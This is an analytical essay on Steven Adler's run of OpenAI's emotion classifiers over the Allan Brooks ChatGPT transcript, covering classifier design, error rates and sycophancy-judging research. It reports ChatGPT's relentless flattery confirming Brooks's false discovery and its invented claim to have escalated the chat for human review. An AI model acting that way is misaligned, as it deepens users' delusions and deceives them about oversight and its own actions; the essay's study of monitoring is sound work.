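# What running a developer's own classifiers over chatbot transcripts can and cannot show

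## The Allan Brooks transcript and the claims built on it

In October 2025 Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, published an analysis of a very long conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a Canadian. For about three weeks that spring, Brooks had believed, with the chatbot's steady encouragement, that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. Adler read the transcript and ran some of OpenAI's own automatic classifiers on ChatGPT's messages. OpenAI had published these classifiers earlier that year for detecting emotional features in chatbot conversations. They labeled the great majority of the messages as agreeing unreservedly with Brooks or telling him he was special.

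Because the tools came from OpenAI, readers took the result as evidence about the company as well as the conversation. Some concluded that OpenAI could have caught the episode as it happened. Others concluded that it had decided not to look, or that it had trained a model that broke the company's published rules. Labels on a stored transcript support some of these conclusions much better than others.

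Journalists and some psychiatrists use the term "AI psychosis" for cases like this one, in which a person develops delusional beliefs during long conversations with a chatbot. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, Fortune, 2025) cites an estimate of at least 17 reported cases by October 2025, at least three of them involving ChatGPT.

### Three weeks in May

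Brooks was 47, a small-business owner in Ontario with three children and no history of mental illness. According to a case summary by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues for a psychiatry podcast, he began by discussing thought experiments with ChatGPT and came to believe that he had found a new formula of enormous importance. He repeatedly asked the chatbot whether the discovery was real, and Jutla and colleagues report that it reassured him more than fifty times.

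The conversation ran to more than a million words and took 300 hours, or about fourteen hours a day over three weeks. Weird Darkness' *The Chatbot That Convinced People It Was Alive* places it in May 2025. In *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*, Wilkins describes Brooks going without food and sleep to keep talking, and writing to safety officials across North America about the dangers of what he had found.

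Brooks's beliefs went well beyond mathematics. *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025), a blog post, reprints part of Adler's analysis, including his list of them. Brooks believed that the fate of the world rested on him, that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet, and that signals from his future self proved he could not die. Brooks says ChatGPT also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to report the weaknesses to the US National Security Agency. When he began to suspect that ChatGPT was misleading him, Google's chatbot Gemini helped him out of the delusion. He was left shaken, feeling betrayed, and worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder.

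Brooks then tried to report what had happened. In this part of the transcript, the word "flag" has a different meaning than it does in Adler's results. Brooks told ChatGPT that OpenAI had to hear about the conversation at once, and ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the matter internally. When Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT said that his expressions of distress had automatically triggered a moderation flag and that it had manually raised another. A few hours later, he asked for the status of the report. ChatGPT answered that "multiple critical flags have been submitted from within this session" and that the conversation was now in line for human review as a serious incident.

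ChatGPT had made all of this up. It cannot send a conversation to human reviewers. Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found the messages convincing enough to ask the company whether it had added this ability since he left, and OpenAI confirmed that it had not. Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* reports Adler's point that ChatGPT also cannot detect whether OpenAI's automatic systems have flagged a conversation. ChatGPT could therefore have produced the same story whether or not an automatic system had flagged this one, so the invented flags are not evidence of what OpenAI's monitoring did in May 2025.

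Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff. He described a severe psychological impact, offered full transcripts, and said he feared that others might not break free in time. After exchanges with an automated screening system, he received a personal reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it kept of their conversations. He objected that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for the trust and safety team or the legal team. The next reply said in general terms that chatbots make mistakes and suggested he give bad answers a thumbs-down. Adler treats the exchange as a serious failure, and it is hard to disagree. But Brooks wrote these messages after he had recovered from the delusion, so they show how OpenAI handled his complaint but not whether it could have noticed the problem earlier.

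### What Adler ran, and what came out

A classifier is a program that labels text as having or lacking some feature. Adler used classifiers from *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study OpenAI carried out with the MIT Media Lab. The researchers called them EmoClassifiers and released two sets, V1 and V2. Each classifier consists of a written question for a language model. In V1, for example, the model receives a snippet of conversation with the last message marked, and a question such as whether the assistant's message uses a pet name like "honey". It answers yes, no or unsure. In Adler's figures, a flag is a "yes" on one message or conversation. A flag may go unseen, and it triggers no action unless someone has set one up.

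Sycophancy, a term used throughout the debate about the case, is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user whether or not the user's ideas warrant it. Nolan recounts that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the New York Times that the model behind Brooks's ChatGPT was working in overdrive to agree with him. The debate also refers throughout to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, which is the obvious place to look for a rule that sycophantic replies might break.

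Adler ran the classifiers over a stored transcript, after the events and from outside the company. Live detection would mean running them during conversations, early enough for a person or a program to step in. Brooks gave Adler permission to use the transcript. Such access is valuable because outsiders otherwise depend largely on what a company chooses to disclose. An article from Santa Clara University quotes Adler's warning, in another of his posts, that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

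Landymore reports that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed the user's uniqueness. The V1 set has neither label, so both probably come from the larger V2 set of 53 classifiers. If Adler scored the same messages for both, more than 75% of them must have received both labels, because fewer than 15% lacked the first and fewer than 10% lacked the second.

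The reliability of these percentages depends on how many messages Adler scored and how he chose them. Landymore reports neither, and the phrase "ChatGPT's messages with Allan" could mean the whole transcript or a sample of it. If Adler scored every message, there would be no sampling error. If he scored a random sample, an 85% result would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way with 100 messages and about two with 1,000, and neither would put the headline in doubt.

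How the messages were chosen could matter much more. A run of consecutive messages from the worst days might look quite different from the early sessions, when Brooks was still trying out thought experiments. The 85% figure would then not apply to everything ChatGPT told him over the three weeks. And if the share of flagged messages rose as the delusion took hold, a single average would hide the rise, which is what a monitoring team would want to see.

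The two labels also cover only the stance a message takes towards the user, not whether the message is true. Perhaps the most alarming thing in the transcript is ChatGPT's invented report to OpenAI, a falsehood about the product's own abilities. Adler found it by reading the transcript, and a check for agreement or flattery would not have identified it as false.

### What Adler concluded and how OpenAI replied

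Adler's conclusion is fairly restrained. "If someone at OpenAI had been using the safety tools they built," he wrote, "the concerning signs were there." He says that signs existed and that these tools pick them up, but his conditional phrasing only implies that nobody was using the tools for this purpose.

Adler put it a little differently to Nolan, saying that OpenAI had classifiers capable of detecting that ChatGPT was over-validating Brooks, and "the signal was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". This could mean that OpenAI was running the classifiers on live conversations and did nothing with the output. It could also mean that the classifiers existed as a research product and nobody ran them on conversations like Brooks's, in which case there was no signal to disconnect. The difference matters a lot for judging the company, and the flags Adler obtained in October are compatible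 with both readings. Landymore writes that OpenAI seemingly does not use the classifiers or, if it does, has not said so.

Adler mostly drew practical lessons from the case rather than making accusations. He wants companies to use their safety tools, staff support teams properly, stop chatbots from misleading users about the chatbots' abilities, and nudge people in very long sessions to start new ones. He told Nolan that such episodes probably come from a complicated mixture of product design, the model's underlying tendencies, the ways some people interact with AI, and the support a company provides.

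An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan in response that "these interactions were with an earlier version of ChatGPT". The spokesperson said the company had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress, with guidance from mental health experts, and that the changes included directing users to professional help, strengthening safeguards on sensitive topics and encouraging breaks in long sessions. In the statement as Nolan prints it, OpenAI did not dispute Adler's percentages or mention the classifiers.

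The spokesperson did not identify the earlier version. *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions*, a Straits Times report on another user's lawsuit, gives some context. OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, found that it had made the chatbot overly agreeable and flattering, and rolled it back. It retired GPT-4o in February 2026. So OpenAI had publicly acknowledged a sycophancy problem in a model from the same season. But the point about versions only partly answers Adler. It is relevant to whether ChatGPT would treat a user this way today, but not to what anyone could have detected in May 2025, when Brooks was talking to the earlier version.

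### Five separate claims

Discussion of the case tends to run together five claims:

1. ChatGPT's replies to Brooks were sycophantic.
2. The model breached OpenAI's Model Spec, and OpenAI's training made it do so.
3. OpenAI could have detected the episode as it happened.
4. OpenAI knew and chose not to act.
5. The replies caused the harm Brooks suffered.

The flags most directly support the claim that the replies were sycophantic, and other evidence supports it too. Adler reached the same view by reading the transcript, Toner described the model in similar terms, and more than fifty assurances that a false discovery was real are hard to describe as anything but sycophantic. Even someone who distrusted the classifiers entirely would have good reason to accept this claim. Each of the other four claims needs more support than the flags provide.

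Landymore writes that the classifiers expose the chatbot's disregard for "safety norms", which comes close to alleging that it broke the rules. Sycophantic replies breach the Model Spec only if the version in force in May 2025 prohibited the behaviour that the two labels identify. Blaming OpenAI's training requires evidence from outside the transcript about how the model came to behave as it did, because Brooks's persistent requests for confirmation or the length of the conversation could also have contributed to the replies.

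Wilkins takes Adler to be saying that the tools could easily have flagged the conversation's dangerous turn. They did flag it when Adler ran them, so in that sense they could have, but Adler already knew which conversation to examine. OpenAI could have picked Brooks out in May only if his conversation had scored differently on the same measures from the many ordinary ones in which ChatGPT agrees with people and compliments them, and if someone had been ready to act on the difference in time.

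The charge that OpenAI knew requires that someone at the company saw results like Adler's, or learned of the problem some other way, while there was still time to act. Owning a tool that would have produced those results doesn't show that anyone read them. The word "chose" further implies that someone made a decision with that knowledge. Brooks has since sued OpenAI, and internal records are more likely to provide evidence of what the company knew and decided than any number of classifier flags.

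The claim that ChatGPT's agreeableness harmed Brooks depends on the unproven premise that he would have fared better if it had been less agreeable. That is plausible, given how often he asked for reassurance and what he did after receiving it, but the effect is difficult to isolate. He was spending some fourteen hours a day in the conversation and going without food and sleep. Labels on ChatGPT's messages cannot separate the effect of its words from the effect of those hours, or show how much of that time he would have spent there anyway.

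## What OpenAI's classifiers detect

Phang and colleagues built the EmoClassifiers as research instruments, although Adler called them safety tools. The aim was to count how often features such as affection or requests for comfort appeared in conversations that no employee would read. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the automated process returned only labels and kept none of the text. The research purpose shaped the questions OpenAI wrote for the classifiers, and a flag means only that a classifier answered "yes" to one of them.

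### How the first set works

V1 has 25 classifiers in two tiers. Each of the five top-level classifiers checks a whole conversation for one broad theme: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem or potential dependence on the chatbot. Vulnerability means openness about struggles or sensitive emotions, and problematic use means signs of compulsive or unhealthy interaction.

The other twenty classifiers are narrower. Twelve apply to the user's messages, six to the assistant's, and two to an exchange (a user message and the reply to it). OpenAI linked each one to one or more of the five themes. A narrow classifier runs only if at least one of its themes was detected. Otherwise the program skips it and records a negative result.

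The filter saves a lot of computing because most ChatGPT conversations have little emotional content. In the main study, OpenAI made roughly 36 million classifications of a little over 3 million conversations. That is about 12 of a possible 25 per conversation, so the program seems to have skipped many questions. A negative result can therefore mean either that the model returned "no" or that the program skipped the question.

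All the narrow classifiers use the same prompt template. It opens with the task, which is to analyze the emotional content of chatbot conversations, and then gives the classifier's name and question. Some general rules follow:

- If the user wants help writing a fictional story, the story itself does not count. The same goes for requests to generate an image.
- If the message has no emotional content, the answer should be no.
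- If the message is extremely short, the model may answer no for lack of information.

The snippet, with its marked message, comes next. The answer must concern only that message, and the earlier ones provide context. The template then repeats the question.

In the paper's example, a user tells ChatGPT that it is their best friend, and the assistant replies "Neat!" A classifier that checks whether the assistant used a pet name should return "no," because only the reply counts and it contains no pet name.

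Several classifiers have exclusions that make them narrower than their names suggest. Expression of Desire, for example, checks whether the assistant expresses a desire for a particular outcome. A plea for the user to keep talking counts, but advice and "I hope you have a great day!" do not. This classifier would probably have returned "no" when ChatGPT urged Brooks to contact the National Security Agency, unless ChatGPT had presented contacting the agency as something it wanted for itself.

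### Whether V1 would have examined Brooks's conversation

The top-level filter would have had little to detect in Brooks's first sessions, when he was trying out thought experiments. None of the five themes covers grandiosity. A person who is elated and sure they have made a historic discovery may show no loneliness, self-doubt or distress.

The later sessions would have had a better chance of passing. If Brooks told ChatGPT that he was going without food and sleep, the problematic-use classifier could have returned a yes. His repeated requests for reassurance might count as dependence, although OpenAI's definition refers to emotional validation and support, and Brooks was asking whether his mathematics was real. ChatGPT's praise might also have triggered the self-esteem theme, which includes "expressions of worth". The conversation would probably have passed V1 at some point, but it is hard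 to say when.

The conversation's million words were also more than most language models could take in at once in spring 2025, so anyone running the filter would have had to cut the conversation into pieces and run it on each one separately. If a piece from the early days failed the filter, V1 would have recorded a negative for every narrow question about that piece.

Passing the filter would still not have produced Adler's results. The six classifiers for assistant messages look for pet names, affection, personal questions, demands on the user, expressions of desire and claims of sentience. None checks whether the assistant agrees with the user or calls the user special. Phang and colleagues give mirroring, which is closer to agreement, as an example of a cue they wanted to capture, but none of the twenty narrow classifiers has that name.

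### The second set

OpenAI wrote V2, the likely source of Adler's two labels, after seeing early results from V1. Each V2 classifier has a question and a list of clarifying criteria. Many also have alternative wordings, so that a researcher can ask the same question in several ways and get a more precise answer than one wording would give.

V2 has no top-level filter, so every question can be applied to every message. The model could have checked Brooks's conversation for agreement even if it didn't seem lonely or distressed. But asking so many questions was too expensive for use across the platform, so Phang and colleagues ran V2 only on conversations from the randomised trial in the same paper and used V1 for their large study of ordinary users. The paper therefore has no figures for how often V2's labels appear in everyday ChatGPT use.

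The paper prints V1's questions in full, but V2's are in the code repository, OpenAI's *Classifiers for "Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being in ChatGPT"* (2025). OpenAI created the repository on 17 March 2025 and updated it on 21 March, so it had written the classifiers before Brooks's conversation in May.

The label "unwavering agreement" could describe one reply that contains no reservations, or agreement that persists after the user has raised doubts. The second is more worrying, and a model can identify it only if the snippet includes those doubts. The exact wording of the criteria attached to the question determines which of these gets flagged.

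### What OpenAI said about reliability

Phang and colleagues checked each V1 classifier against a small set of internal examples and gave each V2 classifier its own internal validation set, but they published no accuracy scores for either version. They said they expected some misclassification and offered the results as "descriptive statistics" of how people use ChatGPT rather than precise descriptions of individual interactions. OpenAI also wrote in its summary that the classifiers "are imperfect and may miss important nuances".

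The main outside check on V1 was a survey. Among roughly 400 heavy users, those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend tended to trigger the top-level classifiers more often. This is decent evidence that the labels reflect real differences between groups of people, but it is little help in judging whether any particular flag is right. The survey did not test V2.

Adler instead used the tools on a single person's transcript. The paper's caution applies directly to each of his individual flags. It applies less strongly to his percentages, because they summarize many messages, but averaging helps only with errors that are more or less random. If a question consistently counts ordinary politeness as agreement, adding more messages will not correct the error.

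Phang and colleagues also warn about a bias that comes with long conversations. In most of their analysis, a single flagged message was enough to flag the whole conversation. The longer a conversation runs, the likelier it is that at least one message triggers a flag by mistake. They therefore tested an adjusted score. For a conversation with N classified messages, m of them flagged, it gives the probability that a random draw of K messages includes at least one flag:

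1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N, and K is the length of a standard conversation. Suppose K is 20 and 10 of a conversation's 1,000 messages are flagged. The simple rule gives the conversation a full score of 1, while the adjusted score is about 0.18. If 850 messages are flagged, the adjusted score is almost exactly 1.

This bias does not affect Adler's result, because he reported the share of messages that were flagged, and that share does not rise just because a conversation is long.

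A more serious caution about his figures is that performance depends on which language model answers the questions. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four open-weight models could judge, turn by turn, whether a simulated user held delusional beliefs. Their F1 scores, which penalize both missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.33 to 0.87. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional turns, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly labeled 62% of the turns without delusions as delusional.

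Some of these models are small, and anyone checking the Brooks transcript could have used a stronger one. But a figure like 85% depends on both the question and the model used to answer it, so it would be more convincing if several models gave similar percentages on the same messages.

### Agreement, validation and confirming a delusion

Even a perfectly accurate agreement classifier would flag very different kinds of replies. The agreement may be correct, or merely polite. The user may have asked for it, as part of a game or for encouragement. It may also confirm a belief that is harming the user.

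*DelusionEval* (2026), a chatbot test built on real transcripts from people who reported psychological harm, gives examples of several of these under sycophancy. In one, a user announces 30 days of sobriety and the chatbot congratulates them, as most friends would. In another, a user cites his talent as a salesman and asks the chatbot to be optimistic instead of conservative, and it cheerfully offers to remove the guardrails.

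In a third, more disturbing example, the user has noticed that a remembered event involving a car never took place, and wonders whether something implanted the memory. The chatbot praises the user for catching this, then says the memory came from another timeline. This explanation turns evidence against the delusion into support for it. The reply sounds like agreement, and the user was partly right, since the event had not happened, so a label for agreement would not capture the problem. *DelusionEval* does have a separate label for dismissing counterevidence.

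Emotional validation differs from agreement, at least in principle, because one can acknowledge what a person feels without accepting what the person believes. But researchers differ on where validation ends and agreement begins. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a set of measures of sycophancy, includes a prompt for judging only whether a reply is emotionally validating. Its definition covers sympathy and concern, but also respect for the user's "perspective or self-view". If a user believes he has saved the world, respecting his self-view comes close to endorsing that belief.

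*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of AI companions, puts each reply into exactly one category, with separate categories for emotional validation and for agreement with a belief or opinion. If a user complains about a partner and the chatbot answers that the partner's priorities seem to be elsewhere, the instructions classify the reply as validation. But the chatbot has also accepted the user's account of a person it knows nothing else about, so a classifier for agreement could reasonably flag the same reply.

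The distinction matters in practice for psychiatrists. Aquilina and colleagues describe a clinical principle called non-collusive empathy, which means acknowledging the distress of a person with delusions without endorsing the delusion, and steering the person towards coping and professional help. Their experiment tested how well chatbots separate acknowledging distress from endorsing a delusion.

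They started from 40 reported cases of delusions that chatbots had reinforced and used a language model to create 30 fictional people with similar histories. A second model played these people in 16-turn conversations with six chatbots, producing 4,200 conversations. Each person appeared in two matched versions. In both, the person became increasingly distressed and eventually thought about self-harm or harming others. In one, the person also had a delusional belief, such as that the AI was sentient or that they had received a spiritual revelation. Another model scored the chatbots' replies for several features, including emotional validation, confirmation of the delusion and enabling harm.

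In the delusional conversations, 73–81% of the four open-weight chatbots' replies that validated the user's emotions were unsafe, meaning that they also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm. In the matched conversations about distress alone, 28–38% were unsafe. Every chatbot confirmed delusions in fewer than 6% of turns in those conversations, so most of the unsafe replies there presumably enabled harm in some other way.

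A classifier that detected only validation would have flagged all of these replies, both safe and unsafe. Replies that did neither of the harmful things would have made up roughly a fifth to a quarter of its flags in the delusional conversations and most of its flags in the distress-only conversations.

In a further analysis of the delusional conversations, long runs of replies that accepted the user's premises were associated with fewer attempts to direct the user to help (a correlation of −0.44). In the distress-only conversations, such runs were associated with slightly more attempts (+0.26). Runs of emotional validation were associated with fewer attempts in both groups, to a similar degree. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that the risky pattern was validation combined with acceptance of the delusional premise, not validation in itself. They hypothesize that each unchallenged premise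 makes a later intervention harder.

Chatbots can avoid confirming delusions without becoming cold. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 each confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of turns in the delusional conversations, compared with 41–61% for the open-weight chatbots. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more dismissive of users' feelings, while GPT-5.5 was more often warm without endorsing the belief.

The 73–81% figure is not an estimate of how many of ChatGPT's validating replies to Brooks were harmful. The experiment used simulated users and conversations of only 16 turns, while Brooks's lasted 300 hours, and none of the six chatbots was a ChatGPT model from spring 2025.

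In human checks on the scoring, the annotators' agreement was 0.77 on whether a reply confirmed a delusion but only 0.40 on whether it validated emotions, where 1 is perfect agreement. The lower figure casts some doubt on which replies count as validating. The higher agreement on delusion confirmation, the more serious feature, is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a classifier for it.

### Three invented replies

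A few made-up cases show how much the choice of question matters. Suppose that three people write to a chatbot:

- A student says that 0.999…, with the nines going on forever, equals 1, and asks whether this is right. The chatbot replies, "Yes, you're exactly right."
- A man says that his friends laughed at his theory and that he felt humiliated. The chatbot replies, "Of course that hurt. Anyone would feel that way."
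- A man says that his formula can bring down the internet's security, and asks whether to warn the government. The formula is nonsense. The chatbot replies, "Yes, the formula works, and you should warn them today."

Suppose a classifier built on V1's template receives each reply as the marked message, with the user's message as context. The table gives the most natural answers to three illustrative questions that are not OpenAI's.

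| Reply | Does it agree without reservation? | Does it validate the user's emotions? | Does it confirm a delusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the student | Yes | No | No |
| To the humiliated man | Yes or unsure | Yes | No |
| To the man with the formula | Yes | Probably not | Yes |

The agreement question does not distinguish the student's correct arithmetic from the dangerous reply about the formula. The validation question flags the kind reply and probably misses the dangerous one. Only the third question isolates the dangerous reply, and to answer that question, the model has to judge whether the formula works. Judging a claim may be easy when someone says they are immortal, but it can be hard when the claim comes with pages of plausible-looking mathematics.

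The general rules in V1's template also call for a "no" whenever a message has no emotional content. The replies to the student and to the man with the formula are both dry statements, so a model that followed this rule strictly could answer "no" to the agreement question for both. The classifier might then miss a flat, factual-sounding confirmation of a delusion that it would catch in gushing language.

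Small changes in wording matter too. If the chatbot had told the humiliated man, "Of course that hurt, but they'll understand once the world sees what you've discovered," the reply would still count as emotional validation, but it would also confirm his belief in the theory.

In Brooks's case, we know from sources other than the classifiers that his discovery was false, so any reply that agreed with him about it confirmed a false belief. But over 300 hours he and ChatGPT must have discussed other things, and agreement about those could have been harmless. To learn how many of the flagged replies confirmed the delusion, someone would have to read them or ask a classifier a different question.

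## Classifier error and the missing comparison transcripts

Adler found that the classifier flagged 85% of ChatGPT's messages for unwavering agreement. The true share could be higher or lower, because a classifier can flag messages that lack a feature and miss messages that have it. Readers can calculate how much error it would take to change the finding, but to judge whether 85% is unusual, they would need to know how often the same classifier flags messages in ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

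### Correcting the flag rate

A classifier's answer on any one message falls into one of four boxes:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Message has the feature | Correct flag | Miss |
| Message lacks the feature | False flag | Correct negative |

Sensitivity is the share of messages in the top row that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share in the bottom row that it does not flag. The false positive rate is the share in the bottom row that it does flag, so a specificity of 80% means a false positive rate of 20%.

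The flag rate mixes correct and false flags. If p is the true share of messages with the feature, then:

flag rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives the correction:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

OpenAI published no accuracy scores, so the values below are assumptions. They take the flag rate as 85% and the sensitivity as 95%.

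| Assumed specificity | True rate |
|---|---|
| 95% | 89% |
| 80% | 87% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 30% | 60% |

Moderate classifier error would barely change the result. The true share of ChatGPT's replies that agree unreservedly would be below half only if the classifier wrongly flagged more than 75% of the replies that don't.

The correction is small because the feature is so common. If most messages really agree with the user, few are left for the classifier to flag by mistake. The same classifier would do much worse with a rare feature. If 2% of messages had the feature, then at 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity the classifier would flag about 21% of all messages, and nine in ten of those flags would be wrong.

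Correcting for misses, by contrast, raises the estimate. At 80% specificity, lowering the assumed sensitivity from 95% to 90% raises the estimated true rate from 87% to 93%. Below 85% sensitivity, the formula gives a true rate above 100%, so the assumed error rates cannot be right for those messages.

The formula also treats the flag rate as exact, although Adler seems to have scored only a sample. All Global News' *ChatGPT Delusions*, which appears to be a repost of a TechCrunch report, gives the number of messages as 200. If he drew them at random, the margin of error on 85% is about plus or minus five percentage points. Correcting for classifier error widens it. The true rate would be between 80% and 93% at 80% specificity, and between 40% and 80% at 30% specificity. The claim that most replies were agreeable is in doubt only if specificity is about as low as in the second case.

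### How well language models judge sycophancy

Deciding whether 30% or 80% is the more realistic specificity requires data. Several research groups have compared a language model's labels for sycophancy with human labels.

Researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Raw agreement percentages can mislead when a label is common. For example, two raters who each flag 90% of messages at random will agree 82% of the time.

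In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o classified whether a chatbot's reply suggested that the person asking had done something wrong. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), GPT-4.1 labeled the stance a reply took towards the user's actions or opinions, using detailed instructions that separated stance from tone and politeness. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots use long-term memories, includes a judge that separates sycophantic failures from acceptable replies.

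Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four chatbots 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were. GPT-4o then judged whether each reply validated the poster, softened its criticism, or accepted the poster's framing of events. Two people checked 100 of the replies, and the kappas below cover those on which they agreed.

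| Work | What the model judged | Replies checked | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* | Stance towards the user | 140 | Above 0.75 |
| *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* | Whether the reply faulted the user | 300 | 0.63 |
| *PersistBench* | Sycophantic failure or acceptable reply | 50 | 0.54 |
| Klem and Peters | Softened criticism | 74 | 0.38 |
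| Klem and Peters | Validation | 79 | 0.35 |
| Klem and Peters | Accepting the user's framing | 83 | 0.29 |

The judges did best on narrow questions about the position a reply took and worst on questions about its manner. That is mildly encouraging for Adler's agreement label, which is about position, if the wording of OpenAI's question separates position from manner.

When tested on detecting fault-finding, the judge model agreed with the majority of three human raters 81.5% of the time, while the raters agreed with one another 75.2% of the time. The comparison slightly favors the model, because a majority verdict is more consistent than a single rater's. Still, the model seems to have been about as reliable as one more human rater.

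Klem and Peters' judge flagged too many replies. It marked 51.8% of replies as accepting the user's framing, while the two people marked 30.1%. Klem and Peters' agreement figures imply that the judge wrongly flagged about 29% of the replies without softened criticism, 41% of those that did not accept the user's framing and 48% of those without validation, so its specificity was between 52% and 71%. The *PersistBench* figures imply a specificity of about 74%. In Adler's case, if we still assume 95% sensitivity, specificities from 52% to 74% would give true rates of roughly 79% to 86%.

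Other judges err in the opposite direction, by missing sycophancy. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a study of AI tutors, used two model judges. Its authors reviewed all 530 cases where the judges disagreed and labeled 520 of them sycophantic. They also checked 100 cases where the judges had agreed, and changed ten from a pass to sycophantic. The hard cases mixed correction with reassurance and partial concession, and a judge could easily take the correction as enough for a pass. If OpenAI's classifier had the same weakness, 85% would be an underestimate.

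Borrowing error rates from another study has limits, however. Klem and Peters' figures for validation imply a sensitivity of 82% along with the 52% specificity. Using both in the formula turns Adler's 85% into a true rate of 109%, which is impossible. Klem and Peters' judge worked on single replies to Reddit posts, and its error rates evidently don't apply to a different classifier reading a very different conversation.

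People also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators labeled 48 interactions using a written rubric. Pairs of annotators agreed on the final verdict 86.1% of the time, and a statistic similar to kappa was 0.67. A different group of careful readers might therefore arrive at a somewhat different "true rate."

The best check would be for several people to label Adler's own sample. If it had 200 messages, the classifier would flag about 170 and leave 30 unflagged, and people could read all 200. Their labels would give the classifier's error rates on this conversation and, without the formula, the share of agreeable replies.

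### One false flag in a long conversation

Classifier error becomes a much bigger problem when a single flagged message marks a whole conversation. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages that lack a feature, and its errors are independent. A 20-message conversation without the feature then has an 18% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99²⁰). The chance rises to 63% with 100 messages and to over 99.99% with 1,000. Under this rule, almost any conversation as long as Brooks's would be marked as having almost any feature.

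Phang and colleagues' adjusted score, which is the chance that a random draw of messages includes a flagged one, reduces this effect. If a conversation has 100 classified messages and two are flagged, the chance that a draw of ten misses both is 90/100 × 89/99, or about 0.81. The adjusted score is therefore about 0.19, whereas the simple rule would give 1.

When Phang and colleagues applied the correction to their trial, the heaviest users still had more flagged conversations than the lightest, but the difference was smaller, so length accounted for only part of it. Their larger study of ordinary users was less prone to this problem because the model read each conversation as a whole and gave a single answer.

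The correction has a drawback for safety work because it discounts correct flags as heavily as false ones. If one message in 1,000 contains a real threat and the draw is again ten messages, the adjusted score is only 0.01. That may be sensible for measuring how common a feature is, but a safety team would want to read that message.

None of this affects Adler's 85%, which is a share of messages.

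### Transcripts from 19 people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published study of conversations like Brooks's. It uses chat logs from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or from those people's families. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Of the chats whose model could be identified, 81% were with GPT-4o.

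Many of the stories resemble Brooks's. Nine logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involved discussions of whether the AI was sentient. Two people felt they had to report their discoveries to authorities. One participant died by suicide.

Moore and colleagues found participants in three main ways. From September 2025 to January 2026, they ran a survey seeking volunteers, about how chatbots might unintentionally cause harm. The Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots, passed on other logs with the owners' consent, and journalists referred some of the people they had interviewed. The researchers also thank Brooks for helping to connect them with participants. They excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to process, or showed no evidence of delusions.

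The researchers read logs to draw up 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message. The language model Gemini 3 Flash then scored the messages against the codes from 0 to 10, with the three preceding messages as context. A score of seven or more usually counted as a flag, though some codes required nine.

The paper's main result is that chatbots showed sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages, averaged across participants, but the figure in its introduction is more than 80%. Averaging across participants keeps one person, who contributed 31% of all the messages, from dominating the result.

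Sycophancy here is a group of six codes, some of them fairly mild. The most common, positive affirmation, appeared in 65% of chatbot messages. It covers emotional reassurance and explicit praise for the user's ideas or efforts, including "You're on the right track". In 36% of messages, the chatbot restated what the user had said to show understanding, as a good tutor or counsellor often does. Two other codes are more specific to these cases. The chatbot claimed historic, cosmic or spiritual importance for the user or the ideas in the chat in 37.5% of messages, and endorsed a delusion in 29%.

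To check the model's labels, the researchers took ten flagged messages and ten random ones for each code, 560 in all. Three people labeled each message. Their agreement was 0.613 on a version of kappa for several raters. The model matched the majority label on 77.9% of messages, with a kappa of 0.566.

The random half of the sample gives a better idea of how the model performs on unselected messages. There it missed 24% of the messages that people said had a feature and wrongly flagged 11.8% of those that did not. Because most codes are rare, these false flags led the model to flag 49 of the 280 random messages, nearly twice the 25 in which people found the feature.

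Accuracy also varied a lot between codes, although 20 messages per code is a small test. People accepted 15 of the model's 18 flags for positive affirmation and nine of its 12 for endorsing a delusion, but only four of its 13 for grand significance. If that last ratio held across all the logs, the true share for grand significance would be nearer 12% than 37.5%. This is a reason for caution about Adler's figure of more than 90% for affirming the user's uniqueness, which depends on a related judgment.

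The model also did poorly on the code for chatbots that misrepresent their own abilities, as ChatGPT did when it told Brooks it had reported the conversation to OpenAI. People accepted five of the model's 14 flags for this code. A few messages may not be enough for a model to determine what the chatbot could really do.

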